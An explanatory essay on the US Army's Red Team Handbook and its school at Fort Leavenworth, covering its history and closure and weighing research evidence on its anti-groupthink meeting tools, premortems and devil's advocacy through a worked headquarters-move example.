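# The US Army's Red Team Handbook and Its Methods Against Groupthink

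## What the handbook is and where it came from

The *Red Team Handbook* was the teaching manual of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. From 2006 the school trained officers, most of them majors, to question their own side's plans and to keep staffs from agreeing too early. The Army calls this red teaming, a term that also covers threat emulation, in which people play the enemy to test a plan or a defence. UFMCS left threat emulation to the Army's intelligence school and taught the structured questioning of an organisation's plans and assumptions by trained people who work for its leader. The handbook collects procedures for this, many of which need little more than a room, some index cards and a whiteboard.

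Version 9.0 of UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook*, from 2018, opens with a leader calling in an organisation's key people and top planners to write next year's plan. They have had similar training, work in the same surroundings and know who outranks whom. The meeting goes smoothly because the group settles most questions by what it thinks the leader wants, what the senior people suggest and what "everyone knows". The plan goes into effect and fails. UFMCS offers several possible causes. The group may have misread the leader, or what everyone knew may have been wrong. Perhaps nobody looked for an alternative to the usual way, or a junior person saw the flaw but was afraid to contradict a superior. An adversary may also have done something that wrecked the plan, which can happen even when a group argues freely.

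### Groupthink, in Janis's sense and the Army's

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the word "groupthink" its technical meaning in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a book about American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He used it to describe how people think when they belong to a cohesive group and their striving for unanimity overrides their motivation to appraise the alternatives realistically. Cohesion is central because people who value their membership stop looking for reasons to disagree. Janis's list of symptoms included self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, stereotyped views of opponents, and "mindguards", members who appoint themselves to keep unwelcome information away from the group.

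UFMCS credits Janis but uses "groupthink" much more broadly than he did. Its account starts much as his does, with an in-group that feels superior to outsiders and presses its members to conform. It then adds people who will not contradict the boss because doing so could hurt their careers, extroverts who dominate while introverts keep their ideas to themselves, and speakers who shut down questions with "we can all agree that". UFMCS also describes mind guards differently, as senior people who stop a group from following certain lines of reasoning. Janis's mindguard need not outrank anyone, and mainly filters what reaches the group from outside.

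This looseness matters in practice. A captain may stay silent in front of a colonel out of worry about the colonel's reaction, without feeling any special attachment to the group or wish for unanimity. Anonymous cards are a sensible remedy for that worry, but a less obvious one for a close group whose members have sincerely talked themselves into the same opinion. The looseness also means that some of the handbook's tools could work even if Janis's theory, which later research has supported only in part, turned out to be wrong.

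### A school with a cover name

The school came out of the Iraq war. Steve Rotkoff, a retired colonel who later became its director, described its origins in No Way Out's *Red Teaming with Colonel (Ret.) Steven Rotkoff*, a podcast interview from about late 2023. In 2004 he was working on lessons learned for the Army's intelligence chief. Senior officers had accepted by then that Iraq had not gone as they expected, and the prevailing belief in Army intelligence was that a commander with all the information would always decide correctly. Rotkoff's experience before the invasion contradicted this. Plenty of people had told the planners what they would meet in Iraq, but the planners could not take it in or bring themselves to challenge their seniors. Coffee or Die Magazine, a military news outlet, gives a similar account, in which a Pentagon lessons-learned team blamed groupthink and rigid preconceptions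 for slow adaptation to insurgents in both Iraq and Afghanistan.

General Peter Schoomaker, then the Army's Chief of Staff, had come up through special operations, where a team preparing a mission would have others attack its plan or play the enemy. He wanted something similar for the wider Army. UFMCS's *Red Teaming Handbook v7*, quoting a conversation from spring 2006, gives the aim as helping commanders and staffs "escape the gravitational pull of Western military thought." Schoomaker also chose the school's name. According to Rotkoff, the founders wanted to call it Red Team University, but Schoomaker chose a deliberately misleading name because he did not want adversaries to know that the Army was investing in red teaming.

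Sources disagree on the founding year. Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020), an article by the civilian graduate Bryce Hoffman, gives 2004, as does Coffee or Die. UFMCS itself gives 2005, and the U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006. The likeliest explanation is that the Army took up the idea in 2004, set up the organisation in 2005 and began teaching in 2006. A local newspaper report supports the last two dates. In *Army pilot program graduates students*, Richmeier (2006) wrote that the Army had established the school "last year" and that its pilot course began in January.

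That course lasted 18 weeks and ended with a ceremony in May 2006. Eighteen people graduated, among them Army, Navy and Marine personnel, members of the Texas Army National Guard and civilian employees. The first director, Greg Fontenot, called the place a "university without an athletic director, without a stadium but with high ambitions." There were no lectures. Instructors led seminars, and one panel on terrorism put FBI and police representatives alongside a former terrorist. By August 2012 UFMCS was offering four lengths of course:

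- 18 weeks for red team leaders, normally majors to colonels
- 9 weeks for a "stop-gap" version of the leader course, with priority for units about to deploy
- 6 weeks for red team members
- 2 weeks for practitioners in organisations that had no designated red team

Rotkoff remembers the school's early curriculum as much like that of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, which Fontenot had run, with heavy reading and historical case studies, plus anthropology. The school taught anthropology because, in Rotkoff's words, troops had gone in believing that inside every Iraqi was a "little American just struggling to get out". Groupthink became a main focus only later, after General Martin Dempsey, then head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, read *The Starfish and the Spider*, a book about organisations that work without central control. He asked UFMCS to help make the Army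 more like them. Rotkoff spent two years running a programme with Ori Brafman, who co-wrote the book and brought in people who practised groupthink mitigation and liberating structures. Liberating structures are a published set of short meeting formats by Henri Lipmanowicz and Keith McCandless, designed to include everyone present. When Fontenot retired, Rotkoff took over and rebuilt the course around four pillars.

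### The versions

The handbook went through the same shift, somewhat late. UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* (2012), the sixth version, explains that the first appeared in 2006 and that the school revised it nearly every year, dropping what users in the field had not found useful. Its table of contents is full of planning procedures and intelligence analysis techniques. It includes avoiding groupthink in its definition of red teaming but lists none of the liberating structures. They had been added by version 7.0, which was retitled *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook 7.0* (TRADOC G2, 2015), though its page headers still read "Red Teaming Handbook v7". Version 9.0 went back to the title *Red Team Handbook*.

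Between 7.0 and 9.0 the book moved away from Army staff work. The 2015 chapter on groupthink includes sections on the Military Decision Making Process, the Army's standard planning sequence, and on red teaming during problem framing and operational design. Those sections are missing from the 2018 contents, which have a new chapter on creative thinking. Of the 57 entries in the 2015 techniques chapter, 40 survive. Most of the 17 that UFMCS cut were reference material, such as lists of cognitive biases, logical fallacies and questions to ask at each planning step, though two analytic techniques went as well (the quality of information check and "red team analysis"). Eight entries are new to the chapter:

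- Appreciative Interview
- Assumption Sensitivity Analysis
- Gallery Walk
- Mind Mapping
- State-Elaborate-Exemplify-Illustrate
- Think-Write-Share
- Who Am I?, which had its place in the self-awareness chapter in 2015
- Yes, And…

As a result, a civilian could learn to use the book more easily, but a staff officer gets less help deciding when to use each tool during planning.

All three versions of the handbook disclaim official standing. In 2018 UFMCS wrote that it was not meant as a textbook, a checklist or doctrine, which in the Army means officially approved guidance on how to operate. In 2015 UFMCS described it as neither doctrine nor the "school solution", the approved answer to a classroom exercise. In the 2012 introduction, however, UFMCS also called the handbook a first step towards developing doctrine for red teaming, while promising not to enshrine the techniques themselves.

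### Four principles and 48 tools

Version 9.0 is based on four principles. The first, self-awareness and reflection, is that people should understand their own beliefs and habits before they criticise others' reasoning. Students kept a daily journal, studied their temperament with a commercial personality model, and told one another about events that had changed how they think. Another principle is fostering cultural empathy. Students try to work out why another group acts as it does, even when they find the behaviour abhorrent, so that planners do not assume everyone shares their values.

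The handbook labels its tools with the other two principles. Groupthink Mitigation (GTM) means using tools that bring in every member's perspective before the group converges on a course of action. UFMCS also requires that individuals think and record their thoughts before the group engages, and that the tools use anonymity to encourage feedback. Applied Critical Thinking (ACT) means using tools to review a problem by asking better questions. In practice, this means analyzing arguments, examining analogies, challenging assumptions and exploring alternatives.

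Of the 48 tools, UFMCS labels 20 ACT, 8 GTM and 20 both, but the labels are a rough guide at best. Assumption Sensitivity Analysis has only the ACT label, even though each person writes confidence estimates on an anonymous card, which fits the GTM definition as closely as anything in the book. The Onion Model, a diagram of the layers of a culture, has both labels, although its steps include neither private writing nor anonymity. Someone choosing a tool to protect independent opinions would do better to check its steps for private writing and anonymity than to trust its label.

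Most of the tools come from elsewhere, and UFMCS is open about it. The handbook presents only five as the school's own design: the emissary exchange called 1 on 1, 2 on 2; 4 Ways of Seeing; Critical Variables; the Cultural Perception Framework; and Who Am I? The largest debts are to two books:

- *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, supplies six tools, including Devil's Advocacy, the Key Assumptions Check and Team A / Team B Analysis. A structured analytic technique is a written step-by-step procedure meant to make reasoning visible and reduce bias.
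- *The Surprising Power of Liberating Structures*, by Lipmanowicz and McCandless, supplies five, among them 1-2-4-Whole Group and 5 Will Get You 25, and one variant of a sixth.

The premortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has failed and lists the reasons, comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker's *Winning Decisions* is the source of the Frame Audit and the "Ideal Group Process", the overall sequence of producing many ideas, debating them and then narrowing them down. Other methods come from Toyota's engineers, a negotiation manual and a guide for college teachers. The endnotes cite only UFMCS's internal documents for a few, such as Dot Voting and the Gallery Walk. Because the methods have different origins and were built for different jobs, evidence that one works is little reason to think another does, and there is little point in asking whether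 the handbook works as a single method.

### The closure

In October 2020 the school's last director, Mark French, announced that the Army would defund UFMCS from 1 October 2021 and "repurpose our $2.5 million for other priorities." Red Team Thinking published the statement, which gives no further reason. Coffee or Die reported that the Army was also closing its Asymmetric Warfare Group and Rapid Equipping Force, and that it said it was doing so to shift people and money towards threats from Russia and China. The timing suggests that the Army cut UFMCS for the same reason. Rotkoff, who had already left, blames a general search for savings, probably connected with COVID, and a meeting in which nobody understood the school well enough to defend it.

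Critics thought closing UFMCS to save money was a mistake. Steven Bucci, a former Special Forces officer and Pentagon official, told Coffee or Die Magazine that the decision was "shortsighted" and resembled the period after Vietnam, when the Army decided it would never fight another counterinsurgency. Bucci accepted the need to prepare for large wars but said small wars remained more likely and wanted a rebalancing. Hoffman called UFMCS the gold standard for formal red team training and saw its closure as part of a wider turn against critical thinking under President Trump. Hoffman's company sells red team training, so it has an interest in the field's reputation, but the closure also removed a competitor. Hoffman conceded that a course of up to 12 weeks was too much for some commands.

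logos52, a pseudonymous graduate, goes much further in *On Red Team's Closure*, calling the decision to end the course "100% justified" despite considering it a core part of their professional identity. logos52 thinks the principles were sound, but that the tools took too much time and facilitation, and that leaders hesitated over events nobody had foreseen. logos52 would have kept about a fifth of the programme, turning the critical-thinking part into rapid drills and replacing most of the self-awareness work with a half-hour journaling exercise. The post adds that language models can now produce dozens of alternative perspectives in minutes, so the scarce skill is judging which of them matter. This is one former student's opinion, and the post gives no cases or figures to support it. The complaint about time is harder to dismiss because Rotkoff partly agrees with it. Red teaming is meant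 to slow decisions down, and Rotkoff tells people not to attempt it when "the enemy is in the wire".

Army funding for the school was due to end on 1 October 2021, but some teaching was still going on about two years later. Rotkoff told No Way Out that the Army had put the school in a "warm mode", with one administrator and three contractors. A special operations organisation was paying for the contractors, who taught its people first and the rest of the Army when they had time. By then a Pentagon study on reducing civilian harm had recommended a new red team programme, and the administrator, Steve Hall, was helping the Army and the Joint Staff work out where to put it.

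## Getting independent views from a group with ranks

Suppose a colonel has to move a brigade headquarters to a new site by 1 June. Twelve members of the staff, from a lieutenant colonel down to a sergeant who looks after the generators, meet to discuss the plan. Everyone knows that the colonel expects trouble with the radios. Only the sergeant knows that the generators' plugs do not fit the wiring at the new site and that adapters take three months to arrive. In an ordinary meeting, the staff could easily spend the whole hour discussing radios.

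UFMCS recommends giving people time and space to think, countering hierarchy, and using anonymity. These methods address different reasons for the sergeant's silence. Someone quicker may speak up while she is still working out how to explain the problem. She may not want to contradict a colonel. Or she may expect the senior officers to prefer the opinions of people they already trust.

### Time and space: writing before talking

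The facilitator needs a question that does not already contain an answer. "How do we fix the radios?" assumes the radios are the problem, so the sergeant's problem would not come up. The facilitator instead asks, "What is the primary obstacle to this plan?", one of UFMCS's sample questions.

He then runs Think-Write-Share. Everyone thinks alone for five minutes and writes down as many ideas as possible, without censoring any. They then share their ideas in pairs or small groups, using another tool to decide who talks when. UFMCS suggests doing this before any of its other tools, and since it adds only five minutes, there seems to be little reason to skip it. It gives slower thinkers a chance against "spring-butts", UFMCS's term for people who jump up to answer, and against the highest-paid person's opinion.

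A leader can spoil the exercise by thinking aloud during the silence. In the 2015 version, UFMCS advised leaders to keep their preferences to themselves at the start and to demand several options from each member. Asking for several is sensible because someone who writes down only one answer may feel bound to defend it.

The best evidence for writing first comes from research on brainstorming. Psychologists compare groups who brainstorm aloud with the same number of people working alone, then pool the individuals' ideas and count duplicates once. The people working alone usually produce more ideas. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) ran four experiments and traced most of the difference to people forgetting or dropping ideas while they wait their turn to speak. When they put people in separate rooms but still made them take turns, output fell to about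 the level of a real group.

A meta-analysis of 20 such studies by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) also found that working in groups reduced output, especially when groups were larger and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them. They attributed the loss more to social unease than to waiting to speak. Private writing should help whichever explanation is right.

These results count against brainstorming as most offices practise it, but much less against UFMCS's version, in which 10 to 12 people write quietly before the facilitator goes round the room collecting one idea at a time. That is close to pooling the lists of people who worked alone. The experiments mostly counted ideas from students doing short tasks, so they support writing first but don't show whether UFMCS's exact sequence leads a staff to a better plan.

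### Hierarchy: who speaks first, and to whom

Once the twelve staff members have written their notes, the facilitator chooses how they will share them. If they are willing to talk but a few usually dominate, Circle of Voices is the simplest choice. He splits the staff into two circles of six and gives them 60 seconds of silence to think. Each person then has one uninterrupted minute to speak, and nobody speaks twice until everyone has spoken once. In the open discussion that follows, people may respond to others' ideas but not expand on their own, which discourages grandstanding.

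In its chapter on groupthink, UFMCS recommends starting with the most junior person and moving up in rank, so that nobody hears a superior's view before speaking. The steps for the Circle of Voices tool leave this out. Participants speak in turn around the circle and are told not to worry about the order. A facilitator who reads only those steps will therefore miss the advice about rank. To apply it, the facilitator needs to seat people in rank order or call on them by name.

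Having junior people speak first gives them only limited protection. The sergeant still speaks in front of the lieutenant colonel, and the second speaker has heard the first. Reading from notes they have already written helps people stick to what they thought on their own. The colonel can undo all this with a frown or an approving nod, so the safest course is for the colonel to leave the room or speak last.

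Research on groupthink supports this advice about leaders better than it supports Janis's theory as a whole. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, Flowers (1977) trained some team leaders to state their preferred solution early and others to wait until everyone else had spoken. Teams whose leaders waited proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members already knew one another made no significant difference, although cohesion is central to Janis's theory.

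Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well After 25 Years*, found little consistent evidence that cohesion alone causes groupthink, and better evidence that directive leadership contributes to it. Park (2000) tested all the variables in Janis's model together and found support for only a minority of the links between them. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, also found thin support for the full theory. They suggested that close groups go wrong mainly when they are protecting a good self-image from a threat. A colonel can reasonably conclude that withholding their own opinion early on matters more than breaking up a friendly team.

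#### Smaller audiences

The sergeant may find it easier to raise the plugs with one person than with five. The exercise 1-2-4-Whole Group builds on this. Each person writes an answer alone, then discusses it with a partner and adds any new ideas. Each pair then joins another pair, and the four repeat the process while also looking for biases and missing information. Finally, everyone meets to discuss what they found and how their view of the problem has changed.

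In 2015 UFMCS allowed two minutes for the writing and ten for each later stage, about half an hour in all. The 2018 version lets the writing run overnight. A much quicker version described on the podcast The Innovation Show has people spend one minute alone, two in a pair and four in a group. The short form may be enough to get people talking, but two minutes gives a pair little time to explain an unfamiliar technical problem to each other.

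The tool suits a group that needs to develop ideas as well as collect them. It works badly if the colonel joins a pair, because the other person is then directly exposed to the boss's opinion. It is sensible to pair people of similar rank. In the final discussion, the facilitator should also ask junior people to report first so that the seniors don't speak for everyone.

For two or more teams working towards the same goal, UFMCS offers a longer variant called 1 on 1, 2 on 2, Exchange Emissaries. With the twelve staff it runs as follows:

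1. Everyone writes down ideas alone.
2. People pair off and exchange them.
3. The pairs combine into three groups of four. Each group develops its ideas and chooses an emissary.
4. Each emissary goes to another group and explains how the home group sees the problem, what options it is considering and where it is stuck. The hosts try to improve on this.
5. The emissaries return with the feedback and hear what their own group told its visitor.
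6. All three groups report to the whole staff.

UFMCS says that this produces more divergence than 1-2-4-Whole Group, and an outsider may well notice something that four colleagues have missed. But if all three groups name road permits after the exchange, those are no longer three independent opinions, because the emissaries have carried the idea between groups. It therefore helps to collect each group's written list before anyone moves. A group will tend to send its senior member, who may leave out the sergeant's point because he did not understand it, so the facilitator should have the group check the emissary's notes before he leaves.

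#### Facts that only one person has

Even when everyone gets a turn, the group may not use what the sergeant knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full set of facts. When every member had all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. The members of these groups still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter of the groups chose the best candidate.

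In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found the same problem across 65 studies. Groups talked far more about facts everyone had than about facts only one member had. When the facts were divided this way, groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members each had all the facts.

A more orderly discussion may not be enough to fix this. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989) told some groups to review the relevant facts before stating any preference. This led groups of six to discuss more facts, but nearly all the extra facts were ones everyone already knew. Circle of Voices uses groups of about that size, so it may have the same problem. One remedy is for the facilitator to ask for facts as well as opinions. After asking "What is the primary obstacle?", the facilitator could also ask people to write down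 something they know about the move that others in the room may not.

These experiments used students, whose careers did not depend on what the others in the group thought of them. They show that groups neglect unshared facts even when no one outranks anyone else. Fear of a senior officer can only make this worse, but the experiments did not measure by how much.

#### Evidence on the formats themselves

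Direct evidence on liberating structures is weaker. *Liberating Structures* (Lipmanowicz and McCandless, 2017) describes a regional health care meeting where people new to the methods produced a statement of purpose, rules for achieving it and a list of next steps. The participants enjoyed it so much that they decided to hold similar workshops in each country. Their enthusiasm is a fair reason to try methods that take little effort, but it does not show that the plans were good or that the same people would have done worse in an ordinary meeting.

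*Liberating Structures as Pedagogical Innovation for Inclusive Learning* (Singhal, Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of two structures in seven classes at a Norwegian business school. Each class used 1-2-4-All, on which the handbook's tool is based, twice in one session, and once used a format in which students answer the same question with three partners in turn. Before this, only two or three students tended to respond to the lecturer. Afterwards more volunteered, even after the lecture resumed.

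All 127 students filled in a survey straight after the session. They slightly agreed with a statement about appreciating the chance to speak and have other students listen, rating it 5.07 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. The study had no comparison classes and did not test learning. Coaches helped to run the sessions, and Singhal had previously written about the method with its inventors. Singhal and colleagues call for controlled trials that measure more than students' opinions. Their results make it plausible that 1-2-4-All gets more people talking, but provide little evidence on whether a military staff would make better decisions after using it, and even less on the exchange of emissaries, which UFMCS designed itself.

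### Anonymity: scores and votes without names

If the sergeant still will not speak, or if she does and nobody takes her seriously, the facilitator can switch to cards. UFMCS uses 5 Will Get You 25 when people each have one best answer and the leader wants to learn quickly what the group thinks. Everyone writes their answer on a card in as few words as possible. The facilitator collects, shuffles and deals out the cards, and each person scores the card they receive on the back, from 1 (not good) to 5 (brilliant). After five rounds, each card has a total between 5 and 25. The facilitator counts down from 25 and writes the top three to five answers on a board.

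The 2018 instructions include a rule against scoring the same card twice but omit UFMCS's 2015 rule against grading your own. With the 2015 rule, the exercise needs at least six people, because each card needs five graders besides its author. Shuffling alone does not enforce either rule. The easiest fix is to let people who are holding their own card, or one they have already graded, swap again before each round of scoring without saying which reason applies. Graders have to turn the card over to write a score, so they will see the earlier scores unless someone covers them. UFMCS asks people to decide on a score before they look, which relies on self-discipline.

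The totals look more precise than they are. Suppose that graders score independently and that their scores for a card typically fall about a point above or below its average, a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the total of five scores has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, and the gap between two cards' totals has one of √10, or about 3.2. Two equally good cards will therefore finish three or more points apart roughly four times in ten. If all twelve cards were equally good, the highest and lowest totals would still typically differ by about seven points by chance. A lead of 21 points to 19 is too small to show that one card is better, so the staff should treat the leading cards as a group.

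A low total can also mislead. Five people who have never looked at a generator plug may each give the sergeant's card a 2, which leaves it with 10 points. Anonymity stops them from marking it down because of her rank, but they still lack her knowledge. The facilitator should read out every card before dropping any, which takes a couple of minutes for twelve cards. UFMCS warned in 2015 that the tool was "not recommended to make a decision", but unfortunately the 2018 version leaves this out.

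#### From a long list to a short one

Suppose the cards and small groups produce twelve possible obstacles. Dot Voting is better for ranking a list like this because people can support several items. UFMCS gives each person half as many votes as there are options, plus one, so twelve options mean seven votes. Fractions round down, so eleven options mean six. Fewer votes are acceptable, and in UFMCS's example people have only five votes for 21 ideas. Voters mark their dots beside the option numbers on a fresh index card, which keeps the vote secret, unlike stickers on a wall chart. The facilitator decides beforehand whether people may put several dots on one option.

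Similar options can distort the result. Suppose the list has separate entries for generator plugs, generator fuel and a shortage of electricians. Seven people think electricity is the main obstacle and five think it is road permits. Each person has seven dots and may put several on one option. The seven spread their 49 dots over the three electrical entries, which get about 16 each. The five put all 35 of theirs on permits, which come first even though most of the staff thought electricity was the main obstacle. If people may give each option only one dot, separate entries can instead favor electricity, because all seven people can mark all three electrical entries and one problem may fill three places on the shortlist.

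UFMCS calls it "absolutely critical" that ideas do not compete with each other in this way, and tells facilitators to merge overlapping ones before the vote. But a broad heading such as "electricity" may hide the plugs again, so the original wording should stay on the board beneath it. Whoever merges the ideas also has much influence over the result, which is a reason to have the whole group approve the list and to have someone other than the colonel do the merging.

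A leader can ruin both card methods by asking who wrote something, or by trying to guess. In a staff of twelve, the leader can often identify the writer from the handwriting or the subject, since only one person is likely to have written about generator plugs. The facilitator can copy out the cards to hide the handwriting, but people will still report little bad news to a leader who punishes it.

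The staff now has a shortlist of electricity, permits and radios, and will work out a plan for each. Dropping anonymity at that point would be a mistake. In 2015 UFMCS described a three-day session with the leaders of a laboratory at Fort Leavenworth. They had used anonymous feedback to pick their most serious problem, and by the end of the second day everyone seemed to agree on a solution. The facilitator then asked for anonymous verdicts and had the director predict them. The director expected three abstentions and six votes in favour. Three people abstained, but the other six said the plan would not work, mostly because nothing in it would force busy people to supply the data it needed. The group spent the remaining day fixing that.

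This is the school's own account of one session, and it would have had less reason to report a vote that merely confirmed what everyone had said. But the vote took little effort, and the leaders found the flaw before they put the plan into effect. The session also suggests that anonymity at the start of a discussion does not keep people candid to the end, so the colonel's staff should hold a secret vote on the finished plan as well.

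## Testing a plan and its assumptions

The staff now turns its shortlist into a plan. The headquarters will move by road in the last week of May and open at the new site on 1 June, running on its own generators with adapters the sergeant will order today. All twelve people have spoken candidly, but they could still share a mistake. UFMCS teaches several tools for finding errors in a plan the whole group likes.

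### Listing what has to be true

The Key Assumptions Check produces the list that the later tools work on. The facilitator writes the current line where everyone can see it: "We can open at the new site on 1 June." The staff lists every premise behind it, including those nobody has said aloud, and challenges each one. Why must it be true? What could undermine it? Was it true once but false now? How much would the plan change if it were wrong? UFMCS keeps only the premises that must hold for the line to stand. Suppose six survive:

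1. The radios at the new site can reach every unit.
2. The computer network is running before the staff arrives.
3. The civil authorities issue the road permits in time.
4. The generator adapters arrive before the move.
5. The unit now using the site leaves by 20 May.
6. Enough trucks are available.

Planners can avoid this exercise by rewording their assumptions. In UFMCS's example, "We assume fuel will be available" becomes "Our execution will depend on fuel", which is bound to be true and so leaves nothing to check.

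To decide where to start, the staff draws a line between two assumptions whenever one influences the other or needs it to be true. UFMCS examines the assumption with the most lines first and breaks ties with an anonymous method such as Dot Voting. The assumption about the radios has three lines, because the radios need power, an empty site for the masts and trucks to carry them. The one about the adapters has two, because the radios and the network both need power. The staff would therefore start with the radios, which everyone was already worried about.

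Arrows would work better than lines because they would show which assumption depends on which. Nothing else on the list depends on the radios, but two other assumptions fail if the adapters are late. The staff should also consider how much damage each failure would do, since the permits aren't connected to any other assumption, yet the convoy cannot leave without them.

### Putting numbers on the assumptions

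In Assumption Sensitivity Analysis, each person writes on an anonymous card how likely each assumption is to hold, and the facilitator averages the answers. UFMCS's example has six unnamed assumptions with averages of 75, 80, 82, 88, 90 and 93 per cent. Suppose the staff's cards produce the same figures, in the order of the list above. UFMCS multiplies them:

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.3624

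This 36.24% is the probability that all six assumptions hold. UFMCS first mislabels it as the probability that at least one is invalid, though its sample wording a few lines later is correct. The probability that at least one fails is 63.76%, so a commander who read only the first description would think the plan much safer than the calculation implies.

Multiplying is also correct only if the assumptions are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that another fails. Without independence, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from 8% to 75%, given the same six averages. If the move were made 100 times, the assumptions would fail in 25, 20, 18, 12, 10 and 7 of those moves. If no two ever failed in the same move, they would spoil 25 + 20 + 18 + 12 + 10 + 7 = 92 moves, and all six would hold in only 8. If the other five failed only in moves where the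 radios failed too, all six would hold in 75. That is the maximum, because the radio failures alone spoil 25 moves.

Knowing how the assumptions are linked narrows the possible range considerably. In the staff's plan, the radios fail whenever the adapters, the site or the trucks do, so those three add nothing to the 25 moves in 100 that radio failures spoil. The network fails in 20 moves, but 12 of these are the moves with late adapters, which are already among the 25, so it adds at most 8. The permits add at most 18. At most 51 moves are therefore spoiled, and the chance that every assumption holds is at least 49%. If the staff's estimates are right, the 36% from multiplication is impossible for this plan. The facilitator should ask which assumptions would fail together before multiplying any probabilities.

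Averages can also hide the estimate of the one person with relevant knowledge. In UFMCS's example, eight people put the fourth assumption at between 80 and 95 per cent, with an average of 88. The average would be the same if seven people said 95 and a sergeant who had just phoned the supplier said 40. It makes sense to read out the lowest figure for each assumption and ask what could justify it, without trying to find out who gave it.

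The final percentage is a poor way to compare plans, because it falls as a team lists more assumptions. Three assumptions at 90% each multiply to 73%, and twelve multiply to 28%, so the more thorough team seems to have the worse plan. UFMCS also suggests "recrafting" weak assumptions to raise confidence in them. Changing "every unit" to "most units" in the radio assumption would raise confidence in it, but some units would still be out of contact.

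### Imagining that the plan has failed

UFMCS follows this calculation with a premortem. The best time for one, it says, is just before wargaming, when a staff plays through a course of action step by step against an enemy's likely reactions. By then the plan is detailed enough to criticise, and the staff can try out the causes of failure in the wargame. The premortem has six steps:

1. Everyone makes sure they know the plan.
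2. The group accepts that the plan has failed and asks what caused it.
3. People spend several minutes alone, writing down every cause they can think of.
4. The facilitator goes round the room, taking one cause from each person at a time until the lists run out. People may build on one another's ideas, but nobody may judge them, even with a nod or an eye roll.
5. The group returns to the plan, decides how to deal with each cause and assigns it an owner, who works out the changes.
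6. The group keeps the list and reviews it as the plan develops.

In a premortem, the staff assumes the colonel's plan has already failed, so the sergeant can blame late adapters without seeming disloyal to it. If the staff only asked what might go wrong, someone could answer that it probably won't.

Advocates often say that this way of thinking brings a 30% improvement. The figure comes from a 2007 article by Gary Klein, which Collins quotes in *The premortem*. Klein wrote that people are 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" if they imagine that the event has already happened, and credited this finding to Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Their paper, *Back to the Future* (1989), does not support the word "correctly", because they counted and classified the reasons people gave for events but did not test whether those reasons were right. People gave more reasons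 when they took the outcome as certain, and whether the event lay in the past or the future mattered much less. A longer list of causes is useful to a staff, but it may consist mostly of things that would never have happened.

Later experiments have mainly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a university's plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed (a premortem) lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group after the students wrote solutions. Nobody carried out the plan, so the study could not show whether the solutions would work and justify the renewed confidence.

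Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach and compared the effects of a premortem, imagining success and an unrelated task. Only the premortem lowered confidence significantly more than the unrelated task. In another experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss one. They conclude that the premortem led to better ideas, but the results they present are ratings of confidence and understanding.

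*Problems with Premortems*, a poster by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer (2021), reports less encouraging results from a much larger set of studies. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem again reduced confidence. But people who did one blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, especially compared with people who had imagined success. They were also no more likely to do anything, such as research, to improve their results.

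These people were working alone on their own goals, and nobody assigned them a cause to fix, though UFMCS's fifth step requires this. The result is a good reason not to skip that step. If the staff lists "bad weather" as a cause, the facilitator can ask what the staff could have done about it and who will do it. The experiments support using a premortem to lower a group's confidence, which helps if the group was overconfident, but they give little evidence that the plans get better.

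### Arguing the other side

The premortem does not test the basic choice, since people can list twenty ways for generators to fail without asking whether the headquarters should use generators at all. Devil's Advocacy is meant to test that choice. Someone takes the agreed position, "We should run the new site on our own generators", and argues the opposite, "We should pay for a mains connection." They review the existing evidence, particularly anything the group ignored, and look for new evidence. Then they point out faulty reasons, missing reasons and hidden assumptions in the original case.

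Team A / Team B Analysis suits a staff that is already divided. One team builds the best case for generators and another builds the best case for mains power. Both set out their argument, assumptions and key evidence in the same format. They present, criticise and defend the cases in front of an independent jury of peers, who can pick the stronger one or ask for more research. UFMCS recommends this method only when the organisation will commit significant time and resources, so it would probably be excessive for a choice of power supply.

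Dissent seems to work better when it is sincere. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe the assigned position. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues (2001) found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed. People may find it easy to dismiss an objection that someone was told to make.

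Assigned dissent can still be better than none. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Some groups sought consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which half the group criticised the other half's proposal, or dialectical inquiry, in which half the group developed a counterplan from opposite assumptions. Raters judged the recommendations from both conflict methods to be better than those from consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions. The conflict methods have a drawback for a staff that has to carry out its plan together, because the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again.

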